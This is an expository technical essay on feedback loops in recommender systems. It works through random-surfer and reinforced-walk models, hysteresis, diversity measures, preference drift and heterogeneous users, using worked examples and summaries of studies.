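Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, model a market in which people partly copy each other. Users buy one at a time, in random order. With probability α_u, user u follows a recommendation, which means picking someone from their network and copying one of that person's past purchases. Otherwise, u chooses by taste, picking a given product with fixed probability b_u. Each purchase joins the buyer's history, where others may copy it later. This creates a feedback loop, because products with many past sales are recommended more often.

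Suppose two users would choose coffee with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each copies the other half the time. Their long-run shares of coffee, x_1 and x_2, must satisfy

- x_1 = ½ · 0.8 + ½x_2
- x_2 = ½ · 0.2 + ½x_1

The solution is x_1 = 0.6 and x_2 = 0.4. The users become more alike, but coffee's share of the market stays at 0.5. If only the first user copies the other, their shares settle at 0.5 and 0.2, and coffee's share of the market drops to 0.35.

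For any number of users, the long-run shares are

x = (I − AM)^(-1)(I − A)b.

The column vectors x and b have one entry per user. A is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities α_u. Each row of M gives the probabilities that one user copies each other user, and sums to one.

The formula does not contain anyone's purchase history, so the early sales make no difference in the long run. This holds provided that the expected weight of any single purchase in later recommendations tends to zero, a condition Bressan and colleagues call "the past fades away". Picking at random from a user's whole history meets the condition, because each purchase becomes a smaller part of a growing list. Picking from the last ten purchases also meets it. The condition fails if, for example, users always recommend the first thing they bought.

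The formula closely resembles PageRank with teleportation. To find whose taste lies behind a purchase, one can trace it from the buyer to the person they copied, then to the person *they* copied, until reaching someone who chose alone. This path is that of a random surfer who moves between people instead of pages. If every α_u is the same, the share of purchases that trace back to each user is that user's personalised PageRank, meaning PageRank with a chosen row of starting probabilities v, which here holds each user's share of all purchases. In the one-sided example, three quarters of purchases trace back to the second user, which is why coffee's share moves so far towards 0.2.

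The theorem describes averages over many possible histories, and a single market may not match them. In one simulation, users recommended only from their last 100 purchases. Their chances of recommending the product never settled, and the user furthest from the predicted value stayed about 0.22 away from it. The product's share of each user's total purchases did approach the predicted value.

Convergence can also be slow. If recommendations use the whole history, the error after t purchases is at most proportional to t^(α − 1), where α is the largest α_u. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many purchases at α = 0.5 and ten billion times as many at α = 0.9.

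Bressan and colleagues also calculated how much such recommendations would shift sales on six real social networks, the largest with 41.7 million Twitter users, if everyone followed recommendations 20 percent of the time. With tastes drawn at random, a product's market share never changed by more than 0.2 percent of its original value. This result depends on tastes being unrelated to influence, so that the effects of influential people who like the product and influential people who dislike it largely cancel out. When the researchers added one account that recommended the same product to everybody, the product's share rose by 5 to 50 percent, depending on the network and the tastes.

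### When popularity counts more than proportionally

The copying process settles because recommendations are proportional to past sales. If a product's past share is 10 points higher, its share of the next purchases is only 10α points higher, so any early lead shrinks. A ranked list can break this proportionality because the item with slightly more clicks goes to the top, and the top position attracts many more clicks.

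Suppose a site has two identical items, A and B, and updates its links every week from last week's visits. The surfer follows a link with probability α = 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh on either item with equal probability. Each item's link weight is the square of its share of last week's visits. If A had share s last week, its share this week is

0.1 + 0.8s²/(s² + (1 − s)²).

The table follows A from a starting share of 55 percent. For comparison, the middle column uses weights proportional to last week's share.

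| Week | Proportional weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 88.7% |

A fixed-weight forecast gives only the first week's result. With squared weights, it puts A's share at 57.9 percent, but the feedback loop eventually raises it to 88.7 percent. If A had started at 45 percent, it would have ended at 11.3 percent, although the items are identical. An even split would persist if nothing disturbed it, but it is unstable because a small lead grows by a factor of 1.6 each week. With proportional weights, the fixed-weight forecast instead overestimates A's long-run share, because A's lead eventually disappears.

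Two stable outcomes are possible only if people follow the recommendations often enough, a frequency given by α. Near an even split, one extra percentage point in an item's share last week becomes 2α extra points this week. If α is 0.5 or less, no lead can grow, and the items always end up with equal shares. At α = 0.6, the stable shares for an item are 27.6 and 72.4 percent.

Bressan and colleagues also ran simulations with squared popularity, and concluded that social networks often dampen the growth of a leading product. But they kept α at 0.2. At that value, with two products, an advantage shrinks to at most 0.4 of its size at each step, so each network could produce only one outcome. Their result is weak evidence about users who take most of their choices from recommendations.

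A site that trains on all past visits, not just last week's, has the same possible outcomes but approaches them more slowly. For A to go from 55 to 80 percent of all visits so far, the total number of visits has to grow about 66-fold. On an established site, A's share might barely move during a test of a few weeks and still be on its way to 88.7 percent.

### Surfers who return to familiar places

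Mathematicians study such loops as reinforced random walks, in which the surfer's past visits change the transition probabilities. *The Spacey Random Walk* (Benson, Gleich and Lim, 2016) describes a simple case where every place starts with a score of one and gains a point at each visit. The surfer moves to a neighbouring place with probability proportional to its score. The mathematician Persi Diaconis suggested this as a model of someone getting to know a new city.

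The fixed-weight forecast has a role in the theory of these walks. Let x be the shares of visits so far, and let π(x) be the stationary distribution for the link weights that those visits produce. Michel Benaïm proved in 1997 that, over long periods, the shares approximately follow

dx/dt = π(x) − x,

where t grows with the logarithm of the number of clicks. The shares always move towards the current fixed-weight forecast, but the forecast changes as they move. They can settle only where π(x) = x, that is, where the forecast reproduces the shares that went into it.

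A forecaster who knows how clicks change the weights can search for possible outcomes by repeatedly calculating the stationary distribution, moving the shares part of the way towards it, and updating the weights. It is useful to run this search from several starting points. If the answers differ, the platform's history matters, and no single stationary distribution can describe its future.

In some feedback loops, the long-run share can take any value. Pólya's urn starts with one red and one green ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected share of red stays at one half, but the actual share can settle anywhere between zero and one, with all values equally likely. A forecast of 50 percent is therefore right on average but doesn't predict where a particular urn will settle. The same problem arises with purchases if buyers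 only copy earlier buyers and never choose by taste.

#### The spacey surfer

Gleich, Lim and Yu (2014) introduced the "spacey random surfer" in *Multilinear PageRank*. Their simplest version starts from a second-order model, in which the next click depends on both the current page and the previous one. On reaching a page, the surfer forgets the previous page and guesses it by picking at random from all their past visits. They then follow a link as if they had come from the guessed page, or teleport with probability 1 − α. Pages the surfer has visited often are the most likely guesses, so they have the most influence on later clicks.

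If P_(kj→i) is the probability of going to page i from page j after page k, the long-run shares must satisfy

x_i = α Σ_j Σ_k x_j x_k P_(kj→i) + (1 − α)v_i.

This equation multiplies shares together, so it can have several solutions, whereas the ordinary PageRank equation is linear in the shares and always has exactly one solution when α is below one.

Gleich and colleagues prove that there is only one solution if α is below 1/2. Suppose there were two, and the absolute differences between their shares added up to d. The products x_j x_k would then differ by at most 2d in total, so the right-hand sides would differ by at most 2αd. Since the right-hand sides equal the solutions, which differ by d, d can be at most 2αd. If α is below 1/2, d must then be zero. For a model of order r, the same argument requires α to be below 1/r, which for r = 1 is the usual condition for PageRank. Benson and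 colleagues show that when α is below 1/r, the surfer's actual shares of visits also converge to the unique solution.

The usual α of 0.85 is too high for this guarantee whenever r is two or more. Gleich and colleagues give an example with three pages and α = 0.99 that has two solutions. In one, the second page gets all the visits, and in the other, the three pages get 19, 37 and 44 percent of them.

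Benson and colleagues give another example, with two items and a third-order model. The surfer looks at the current item and two draws from their past visits. With probability α = 0.85 they go to whichever item is in the majority, and otherwise they jump to either item at random, so they land on the majority item with probability 0.925. Each item's long-run share can be 9.8, 50 or 90.2 percent, but only 9.8 and 90.2 percent are stable.

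When α exceeds the limit, several outcomes are possible but not certain. The general guarantee of a single outcome for a third-order model stops at α = 1/3, but this example has only one outcome for any α up to 2/3.

Benson and colleagues also tested the spacey walk on the routes of 1,000 New York taxis between 37 areas. It predicted a taxi's next area as well as a second-order model did, with an error of 0.835 for both, compared with 0.846 for a first-order model and 0.922 for a model that ignored even the current area. Past visits therefore improved the predictions slightly. But no recommender guided the taxis, so the test does not show that feeds create this kind of dependence on past visits.

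### The dispute over search engines

In the early 2000s, long before feeds were trained on clicks, several researchers warned that search engines would create a popularity loop that entrenched well-known sites. A page with many links ranks highly, so more people find it, some of them link to it, and it ranks even higher. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) compared this idea with traffic data in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*.

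They began with two simple models. If people only followed links, a page's traffic would be roughly proportional to the number of links pointing to it. If people only used search engines, traffic would depend on how links affect a page's rank and how rank affects clicks. They estimated the effect of rank on clicks from 7 million AltaVista queries. Combined with the effect of links on rank, this estimate implies that traffic grows as the number of links to the power 1.8, so a page with ten times as many links would get about 63 times as much traffic.

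They then collected link counts and three months of traffic data for 28,164 websites. The traffic data came from users of a browser toolbar made by Alexa, a web analytics company. Average traffic grew less than proportionally with the number of links, and popular sites had a smaller advantage than either model predicted.

A real query ranks only the pages that match it, not the whole web as the search model had assumed, so an obscure page about a rare orchid can come first when someone searches for that orchid. If a query matches one page in a thousand, the thousand most popular pages all have about the same chance of a click from it, because few of them appear in the same list of results. Fortunato and colleagues simulated 4.5 million queries with realistic numbers of matches on a network of a million pages. The result followed the observed pattern over four orders of magnitude.

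This is good evidence against one prediction of extreme concentration, but it does not test the loop. The data come from roughly one point in time, so they cannot show whether traffic led to new links and then more traffic. They also include visits from all sources. The comparison behind the paper's title uses a model of people following links, not a real web without search engines. The simulation also assumes that popular pages are no more likely than obscure ones to match a query.

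The explanation is still useful for recommenders. A popularity loop should be weaker when people receive very different lists, because a globally popular item then competes in only some of them.

### Concentration that is hard to undo

Overlapping lists have the opposite effect in a simulation from *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015). The simulation started from real ratings by 943 users of the film site MovieLens and 1,014 Netflix customers, linking each person to the films they had rated at least 3 out of 5. At each step, every simulated user replaced their oldest film with a new one, which they either picked from a list of 20 recommendations, favouring those near the top, or chose independently of the recommender. The recommender then made new lists from the updated links.

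The recommender suggested films that shared viewers with those a user already had. A setting called θ controlled how much it corrected for popularity, from favouring popular films at θ = 0 to favouring obscure ones at θ = 1. The table shows the Gini coefficient of the number of viewers per film, which is higher when a few films have most of the viewers. In these runs, users always followed the recommendations.

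| | Original data | After many steps, θ = 0 | After many steps, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The same type of recommender can therefore concentrate attention or spread it out, depending on its settings. When the settings favoured popular films, attention became more concentrated than when users chose films in proportion to their popularity. Users choosing by popularity can still pick any film, but a list of 20 recommendations excludes nearly all films, and different users' lists overlapped.

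The researchers then changed θ after the system had settled. Lowering it from 1 to 0 turned an even distribution into a concentrated one, but raising it back to 1 only partly restored the balance. This dependence on past settings, called hysteresis, arises here because a film that has lost all its viewers no longer shares viewers with any other film, so the recommender cannot suggest it. A real platform could deliberately show such films to some users, so the loss may be less permanent in practice than in the simulation.

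The recommender predicted users' real choices most precisely at θ of about 0.6. Raising θ enough to keep concentration at its original level lowered precision by 17 percent on MovieLens and 12 percent on Netflix. Zeng and colleagues measured precision only before the loop started, so the loss after years of feedback could differ. They also show that popularity became more concentrated over time in real data from MovieLens, Netflix and Amazon. This trend fits the model, but the data do not separate the effect of recommendations from other causes.

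#### Two similar boosts

Hysteresis can occur even when no items disappear. In the loop with squared weights, suppose A has reached its stable share of 88.7 percent, and the site then multiplies the weight of B's link by a constant to help B.

| Boost to B | Fixed-weight forecast for A | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| 2.4 times | 87.0% | 10.5% |

The two forecasts differ by half a point, but the outcomes differ by 75 points. The smaller boost leaves A with a slightly lower stable share. The larger one removes A's stable lead, but A's share falls slowly. A still has 82 percent of visits after ten weeks and does not fall below half until week 29. If the site then withdraws the boost, A does not recover and stays at 11.3 percent.

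The timing of the boost also matters. If the site had doubled B's weight while the two items were level, B would have ended with about 89 percent. The same boost barely affects A once A is far ahead. A forecaster therefore needs to know the change in the ranking, how popular each item already is, and how strongly the ranking responds to popularity.

### Individual and collective diversity

The shares of visits also leave out how varied each person's choices are. For example, ten people might each buy only their own favourite niche product until a recommender leads them all to buy the same bestseller half the time. Each person then buys two products instead of one, so individual diversity rises, but collective diversity falls because the bestseller makes up half of all sales.

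Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulated shopping. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories and simulated two further years. A customer picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items. The recommender retrained every month on the simulated purchases. They compared adoption rates from 0 to 1 for several recommendation algorithms.

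The measure of individual diversity was the Gini coefficient of each customer's purchases across the items they had bought, and the measure of collective diversity was the Gini coefficient of total sales across all items. A lower coefficient means more even purchases. Raising adoption from 0 to 1 lowered the average individual coefficient by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the algorithm, but made total sales less even for most algorithms.

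The algorithms LightGCN and NeuMF were the two extremes. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items. Collective diversity fell by 28 percent, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by 110 percent. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm in the study, raised individual diversity the most. It lowered collective diversity at intermediate adoption rates. But at full adoption, collective diversity was about the same as without recommendations and customers' purchases overlapped less, so a feedback loop does not always make people more alike.

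A few months later, the same team revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They used eight algorithms to simulate two years of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and two years of listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. By the end, individual diversity was still generally higher when adoption was higher, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. Total sales on Amazon again became less even. The collective Gini coefficient there was 0.71 without recommendations and 0.95 at full adoption of an algorithm called SpectralCF. It changed much less on Last.fm.

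But when the researchers followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Both findings can be true because, after two years, a customer who follows recommendations may have more varied purchases than one who does not, even though both have less varied purchases than when they started. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from comparing adoption rates at a single date.

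The recommender may not have caused the decline. The adoption rates included zero, at which the simulated users ignore recommendations completely. Their own choices favour items they have often bought before, which can narrow their purchases even without recommendations.

The measure itself can also create a decline in measured diversity. Suppose someone buys coffee half the time and something new the other half. After two purchases the Gini coefficient is 0, because each item appears once. It rises to 0.41 after 20 purchases and 0.49 after 200, although the person's habits stay the same. The coefficient also ignores how many different items someone buys, so a person who buys only two products, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made listening more even mainly by shifting attention between artists that users already knew.

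Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence about the recommender, since everything else in the simulation starts out the same. On Amazon, the comparison suggests that most algorithms make sales less even. Its main weakness is that the simulated shoppers ignore prices and brands and never change their underlying rule for choosing. Barlacchi and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that Lee and Hosanagar (2018) also found higher individual and lower collective diversity in a controlled experiment on a real shopping site.

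## When preferences and catalogues change

In the feedback loops described so far, the ranking changes while users keep the same tastes and choose from the same items. Over a year, tastes and catalogues change too, and the transition matrix changes with them. The surfer then follows P_1 on the first click, P_2 on the second, and so on. If x_0 holds the surfer's starting probabilities, the probabilities after k clicks are

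x_k = x_0 P_1 P_2 ⋯ P_k.

When preferences and catalogues change, so does the transition matrix, and the surfer follows a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain. Each matrix has its own stationary distribution. The stationary distribution of today's matrix describes today's visits only if the distribution of visits converges faster than the matrix changes.

### How fast the surfer settles

The mixing time of a chain is the number of clicks the surfer's probabilities need to come within a chosen distance ε of the stationary distribution π, from the worst starting point. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is the fraction of a crowd of surfers that would have to move to match π. Each click with teleportation multiplies the distance by at most α, so it falls below 0.01 within 29 clicks at α = 0.85 and within six at α = 0.4.

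A surfer with α = 0.85 would settle within 29 items, which can take a feed user only minutes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video app that serves a typical user about 400 videos in 1.8 hours a day, or 29 videos in about eight minutes. The app updates its models in batches, and LinkedIn trains its ranking model on new data every day. The surfer would settle long before the next daily update, and before interest in most news stories had faded.

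Without regular restarts, the surfer's starting point can matter for much longer. In Como and Fagnani's network, where a single page connects two groups of 1,000, the starting group matters for roughly 4,000 clicks. At 400 clicks a day, that is ten days, during which a ranking that retrains daily would have changed ten times.

How far the surfer can fall behind π depends on α and on how fast π moves. Suppose π moves by at most δ with each click, while α and v stay the same. If the surfer is a distance d from π, the next move of π raises this to at most d + δ, and the click then reduces it to at most α(d + δ). A surfer who starts at π therefore never falls further behind than αδ/(1 − α). If a new ranking shifts 10 percent of visits evenly over a day of 400 clicks, the lag at α = 0.85 is at most 0.14 percentage points.

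Bradford, Kovchegov and Nguyen (2012), in *Stable adiabatic times for Markov chains*, give a bound that doesn't need teleportation. They prove that if a matrix changes in equal steps from one set of links to another, and the change takes long enough, the surfer's distribution stays within ε of the current matrix's stationary distribution. The required number of clicks is proportional to t⁴/ε³, where t is the longest mixing time during the change. But for t = 29 and ε = 0.02, the condition in their proof requires more than 350 billion clicks, while the calculation with teleportation requires about 1,600, even if every link on the site changes.

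In the worst case, a surfer without restarts may hardly ever reach some pages. *Random Walks on Dynamic Graphs* (2019) considers networks with two-way links that change while the surfer moves. If the stationary distribution stays the same, the expected time to reach any page grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. But even small changes to the stationary distribution can make that time grow exponentially. *Random walks on randomly evolving graphs* (2020) calls such changes adversarial, meaning that someone would have to choose them to cause the most trouble.

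On most feeds, the surfer's visit distribution should converge faster than the transition matrix changes, so the stationary distribution is a reasonable guide to today's visits. A forecast for next year requires next year's matrix, which depends partly on how people's tastes change.

### One ranking change, three outcomes

Suppose a user chooses between topics A and B, and picks B 10 percent of the time. A new ranking triples B's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves A's at 0.9. If the weights then stay fixed, the random surfer forecasts that B's exposure, measured as its share of this user's visits, will rise to 0.3/1.2, or 25 percent. The next choice doesn't depend on the current topic, so B's expected share reaches this long-run value after one click.

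Now let taste change once a month. If q is the probability that the user would choose B without the boost, B's share of visits with the boost is

c = 3q/(1 + 2q).

The table shows this share if taste stays at 10 percent, if it moves all the way to last month's consumption, and if it moves to the midpoint between the original 10 percent and last month's consumption.

| Month | Taste stays fixed | Taste follows consumption | Taste moves halfway |
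|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 39% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 56% |
| 6 | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| 12 | 25% | 100% | 64% |

When taste follows consumption, the odds of choosing B triple every month and A's share falls toward zero. In the last column, B's share c settles where both q = (0.1 + c)/2 and c = 3q/(1 + 2q) hold. Eliminating q gives c² − 0.4c − 0.15 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.636, or about 64 percent. By then, the user would choose B 37 percent of the time without any boost.

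The first month's traffic is the same in all three cases, so it cannot show which outcome to expect. The outcome also depends heavily on how much the original taste counts. B settles at 38 percent if the original taste counts for three quarters instead of half, and at 86 percent if it counts for one quarter.

The three cases also differ if the platform withdraws the boost after month 3. With fixed taste, B immediately returns to 10 percent. With the halfway rule, it drops to 30 percent and then loses half of its remaining excess each month. If taste simply follows consumption, B stays at 75 percent permanently.

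### Models in which preferences run away or settle

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a user's interest in an item by a number μ with no upper or lower limit. In the paper's simulations, the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small fixed step, and an ignored recommendation lowers it by the same step. Early clicks make later ones more likely, so interest tends to keep rising or keep falling.

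They prove that this must happen if the platform keeps showing the item forever, the steps are bounded, and interest on average keeps rising when it is very high and keeps falling when it is very low. In a second theorem, under weaker conditions, they prove only that μ will at some point pass any given distance from zero. This also covers an interest that nearly always stays close to zero and moves far away only after an enormous number of recommendations, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

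In a linear version of the model, each showing of the item changes the user's interest μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, because every showing brings it closer to that level. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, and if k is below −2, it swings ever more widely. Whether preferences stay bounded therefore depends on k, which nobody knows for real users.

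The simulations compared five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 time steps. All but the random one soon narrowed to the same few items. The paper states that interest in every item rises or falls without limit in this simulation, but this is wrong for about half of them. The researchers drew the amount a click adds to interest from a range centred on zero. When that amount is negative, a click lowers interest and a refusal raises it, which keeps pulling interest back.

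Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender infers from one film that a user may like similar ones. They study matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. It combines the two lists into a score, which gives a predicted probability that the user will like the item. Their simulated user likes items with positive scores slightly more often than predicted, and items with negative scores slightly less often. When the recommender corrects its estimates, the scores move further from zero, and the user then deviates from the new predictions in the same way.

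At a medium setting for how easily the user is swayed, an item with a predicted 62 percent chance of a like has a real chance of 79 percent. When the prediction reaches 88 percent, the real chance is only half a percentage point above it. Since this gap nearly vanishes as the scores grow, the process must slow down a lot.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only resting point is a user with no preferences, provided the items vary in every dimension of the model. From any other start, the estimated preferences get stronger with each update, though the paper leaves open how fast. It shows only by simulation, using artificial items and real film and song ratings, that recommendations also narrow to items matching the user's initial profile. The model comes close to assuming that preferences will keep getting stronger, because it defines the user's taste as the recommender's prediction plus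 a push in the same direction, with no original taste to return to.

The same paper reports a three-week experiment at Facebook with about 37,000 users in each of two groups, all of whom had often seen videos with borderline nudity. Facebook cut the scores of such videos by 90 percent for one group, which then saw fewer and fewer of them relative to the other group. The widening gap suggests that something was adapting, possibly the recommender rather than the users' tastes.

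#### A pull back to the original opinion

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, include an original opinion that never loses its influence. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each article takes a position p of either −1 or 1. After each headline, the user's opinion o becomes

a·o_0 + b·o + g·p,

where o_0 is the original opinion and the weights a, b and g add up to one. People are more likely to click on articles they agree with. The recommender shows whichever side has had the higher click rate so far, except for a small fraction r of the time, when it shows the other side. If one side stays ahead, the user's average opinion settles at

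(a·o_0 ± g(1 − 2r))/(a + g),

with a plus sign if the positive side leads and a minus sign if the negative side does.

In one of the paper's examples, a and g are both 0.15, r is 0.05, and the user starts mildly in favour, at 0.3. The opinion settles at 0.6 or −0.3, depending on which side the recommender ends up showing more often. If it showed both sides equally often, the opinion would settle at 0.15. The user clicks on 77 percent of articles when the opinion settles at 0.6, 64 percent when it settles at −0.3, and 50 percent with balanced recommendations, so the click rate is highest when the opinion is most extreme.

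Rossi and colleagues derived these levels assuming that one side stays ahead. Their simulations suggest that this usually happens, but they did not prove it. Both levels are possible only if the original opinion is weak enough, in this example between −0.9 and 0.9.

In all three models, recommendations change what the user wants and the user does nothing about it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who notices the drift and clicks less. Recommended content affects users directly only if they click on it. Whenever a user's opinion is too far from where it started, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed factor.

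They prove that if constant clicking would push such a user past the limit, the probability of clicking tends to zero. Without social influence, the opinion then returns to where it began. For example, suppose the original opinion has a weight of 0.4, and the previous opinion and the recommendation each have a weight of 0.3. A user who starts at 0 and always clicks on content at position 1 ends up at 0.43, while a reactive user ends up back at 0. If the user's friends keep clicking, their changed opinions still influence the user's somewhat.

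The proof covers one reactive user and a platform that always recommends the same content. The model probably exaggerates how far people withdraw, because its click probability can fall but never recover. Still, a fixed-weight forecast misses this withdrawal. People who distrust their recommendations follow fewer of them, which lowers α and weakens the effect of any ranking change.

### Changed taste or changed supply

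Suppose B's share of a user's visits rises from 10 to 25 percent. The platform may have tripled B's weight. Publishers may have tripled the number of B items, which has the same effect if each new item is as attractive and prominent as the old ones. Or the user may have come to like B more. Only the last is preference drift, but a record of visits looks the same in all three cases.

Many measurements of drift do not separate changes in preferences from changes in the catalogue or in people's needs. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares the mix of product categories in Amazon users' reviews from one period to the next, and describes changing preferences as "a dominant behavioral pattern". But the mix also depends on what is for sale and what people need. For example, someone who buys and reviews a pram may still like novels as much as before.

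Purchases can also change by chance while a person's taste stays constant. If someone likes two categories equally and buys four things in each period, the split between the categories will differ from one period to the next 73 percent of the time.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, analysed 2.65 million videos from viewing histories donated by TikTok users. On any given day people spent much of their time on a few topics, but the topics changed often and users' interests never converged. This is hard to reconcile with models in which a few items take over permanently. But the finding does not show that tastes changed, because the histories contain only what TikTok showed them.

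Researchers can hold taste constant by using automated accounts with fixed interests, so that any trend must come from the platform. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used this method and found no drift towards polarising topics. Accounts interested in both a polarising topic and cooking soon got more of the neutral videos, and there were signs that TikTok suppressed some topics over time. The share of US politics stayed stable. One of the tests had only eight accounts per topic. Because the accounts' interests never changed, the audit doesn't show how real users would have responded.

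A randomised experiment can separate changes in supply from changes in how real users respond. The Chinese app studied by Luo and colleagues ran a brief campaign in spring 2022. For a random tenth of its users, it boosted celebrity videos telling people to go to bed. The researchers followed 200,000 users for nine weeks. The treated and control groups had the same catalogue, so news and seasons could not explain a difference between them. The table shows how the treated group's shares of four of the 38 categories changed in the eight weeks after the campaign, relative to the control group.

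| Category | Share of videos recommended | Share of videos played |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +4.3% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.6% | +1.0% |
| Tech and digital products | −0.2% | −1.6% |
| Cars | −1.8% | −1.9% |

For games and cars, nearly all of the change in viewing came from supply. Tech videos kept about the same share of recommendations, but users played relatively fewer of them.

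People may respond differently to recommendations even if their tastes haven't changed. After the campaign, people played a larger fraction of the videos they received in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think this was because the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

Asking people what they like also gives an incomplete account of their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences of a news app's users with the articles the app showed them and the ones they clicked. The stated preferences covered users' main interests but not the full range of what they read. In the raw logs, the articles users saw were more varied than the ones they clicked.

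Political attitudes are a separate question from what people choose to watch. Experiments on YouTube by Liu and colleagues, cited in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), found "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations.

The cleanest test of preference drift would be to offer people the same list at two dates, or lists that the platform had filled at random. None of these studies did that, so we cannot use them to estimate how strongly people return to their original tastes, the number that mattered most in the example with topics A and B.

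### When the items come and go

Besides stable tastes, a forecast for individual items assumes that the items will stay in the catalogue. An item that a user sees only once has a long-run share of zero, so it is more useful to forecast the expected number of views over an item's lifetime.

Expiry limits how far ahead we can forecast exposure to individual items. With X's 48-hour limit, no post in today's forecast will still be in the feed in three days. A film service that replaces 2 percent of its titles each month would still have 78 percent of today's titles after a year, so a forecast for individual films could be worth making.

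New items are even harder to forecast because they have no recorded clicks from which to estimate their row and column of the matrix. A forecaster can use the average link weights of similar items instead, but this amounts to forecasting by topic.

A growing catalogue can also stop preferences from running away. Jiang and colleagues note that a platform can limit how often it shows each item if it adds items at least in proportion to the number of recommendations. In their simulations, trying every new item first largely stopped the runaway even when the catalogue grew more slowly than that. Recommenders that always chose the items in which interest was strongest or growing fastest did not stop it at any growth rate tested. Adding items works only if users' interest is specific to each item, because a new video about the same conspiracy theory can strengthen the same interest.

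### Forecasting topics or sources instead

Forecasting exposure to topics rather than individual posts avoids the problem of expiry, because topics outlast posts. Suppose a site covers only sport and news. Readers of a sport post choose sport again 60 percent of the time, and readers of a news post choose sport next 20 percent of the time. Sport's long-run share is then 0.2/(0.4 + 0.2), or one third. That share stays the same even if the site replaces every post every day, provided the new posts attract readers in the same way as the old ones.

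The forecast no longer holds if publishers change how much they produce. If the site doubles its output of sport posts and each is as prominent and attractive as before, sport's weight doubles in both rows. The probabilities of going on to sport become 75 and 33 percent, and sport's share rises to 57 percent, even though neither the ranking rule nor anyone's taste has changed. Forecasting topic exposure therefore also requires forecasting supply, which a platform could do from recent posting rates.

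Tracking exposure by topic also hides changes within each topic. Health videos might keep a steady 2 percent of viewing while miracle cures replace medical advice. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such changes are common, if the app did improve its choices within nearly every category. Narrower topics would reveal more of these changes, but they leave less data for estimating each transition and are more likely to appear or vanish during the forecast period.

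The labels can also be wrong. Masood and colleagues found two TikTok videos with the hashtag #reddye, one about colouring hair and the other about a food additive. They grouped videos by their images and sound instead, which avoids misleading hashtags but makes the topics depend on the model that does the grouping.

A publisher that wants to know whether a ranking change will reduce its readership may do better to use sources as states. A newspaper usually lasts longer than a news topic, and its name needs no interpretation. But its share of visits also depends on how much it publishes, and that share doesn't show which articles people read. A newspaper could keep all its visits after a ranking change while its readers move from its foreign reporting to its celebrity pages.

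## When users respond differently

A forecast can fail even if nobody's tastes change, because people differ. Suppose a site offers two items, A and B, to two equally large groups of users. Light users choose B 10 percent of the time, heavy users choose it 90 percent of the time, and each choice is independent of the last, so B gets half of all visits.

A forecaster who has only the combined clicks would estimate a single pooled chain. Of every 100 visits to B, 90 come from heavy users, who choose B again 81 times, and 10 come from light users, who choose it again once. The pooled probability of going from B to B is therefore 82 percent. Of every 100 visits to A, 10 come from heavy users and 90 from light users, and each group chooses B next 9 times, so the pooled probability of going from A to B is 18 percent. B's long-run share in this chain is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.18), or one half. This matches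 B's actual share of visits exactly, as it always does when a chain is built from complete click records.

Now the site triples B's weight. For light users, the weights become 0.3 for B and 0.9 for A, so B's share rises to 0.3/1.2, or 25 percent. For heavy users, it rises to 2.7/2.8, or 96 percent. In the pooled chain, the probability of going from A to B rises to 0.54/1.36, or 40 percent, and the probability of staying on B rises to 2.46/2.64, or 93 percent. The probability of going from B to A is therefore 0.068, and B's long-run share is 0.397/(0.397 + 0.068), or 85 percent.

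| | B's share before | B's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 10% | 25% |
| Heavy users | 90% | 96% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 61% |
| Pooled chain | 50% | 85% |

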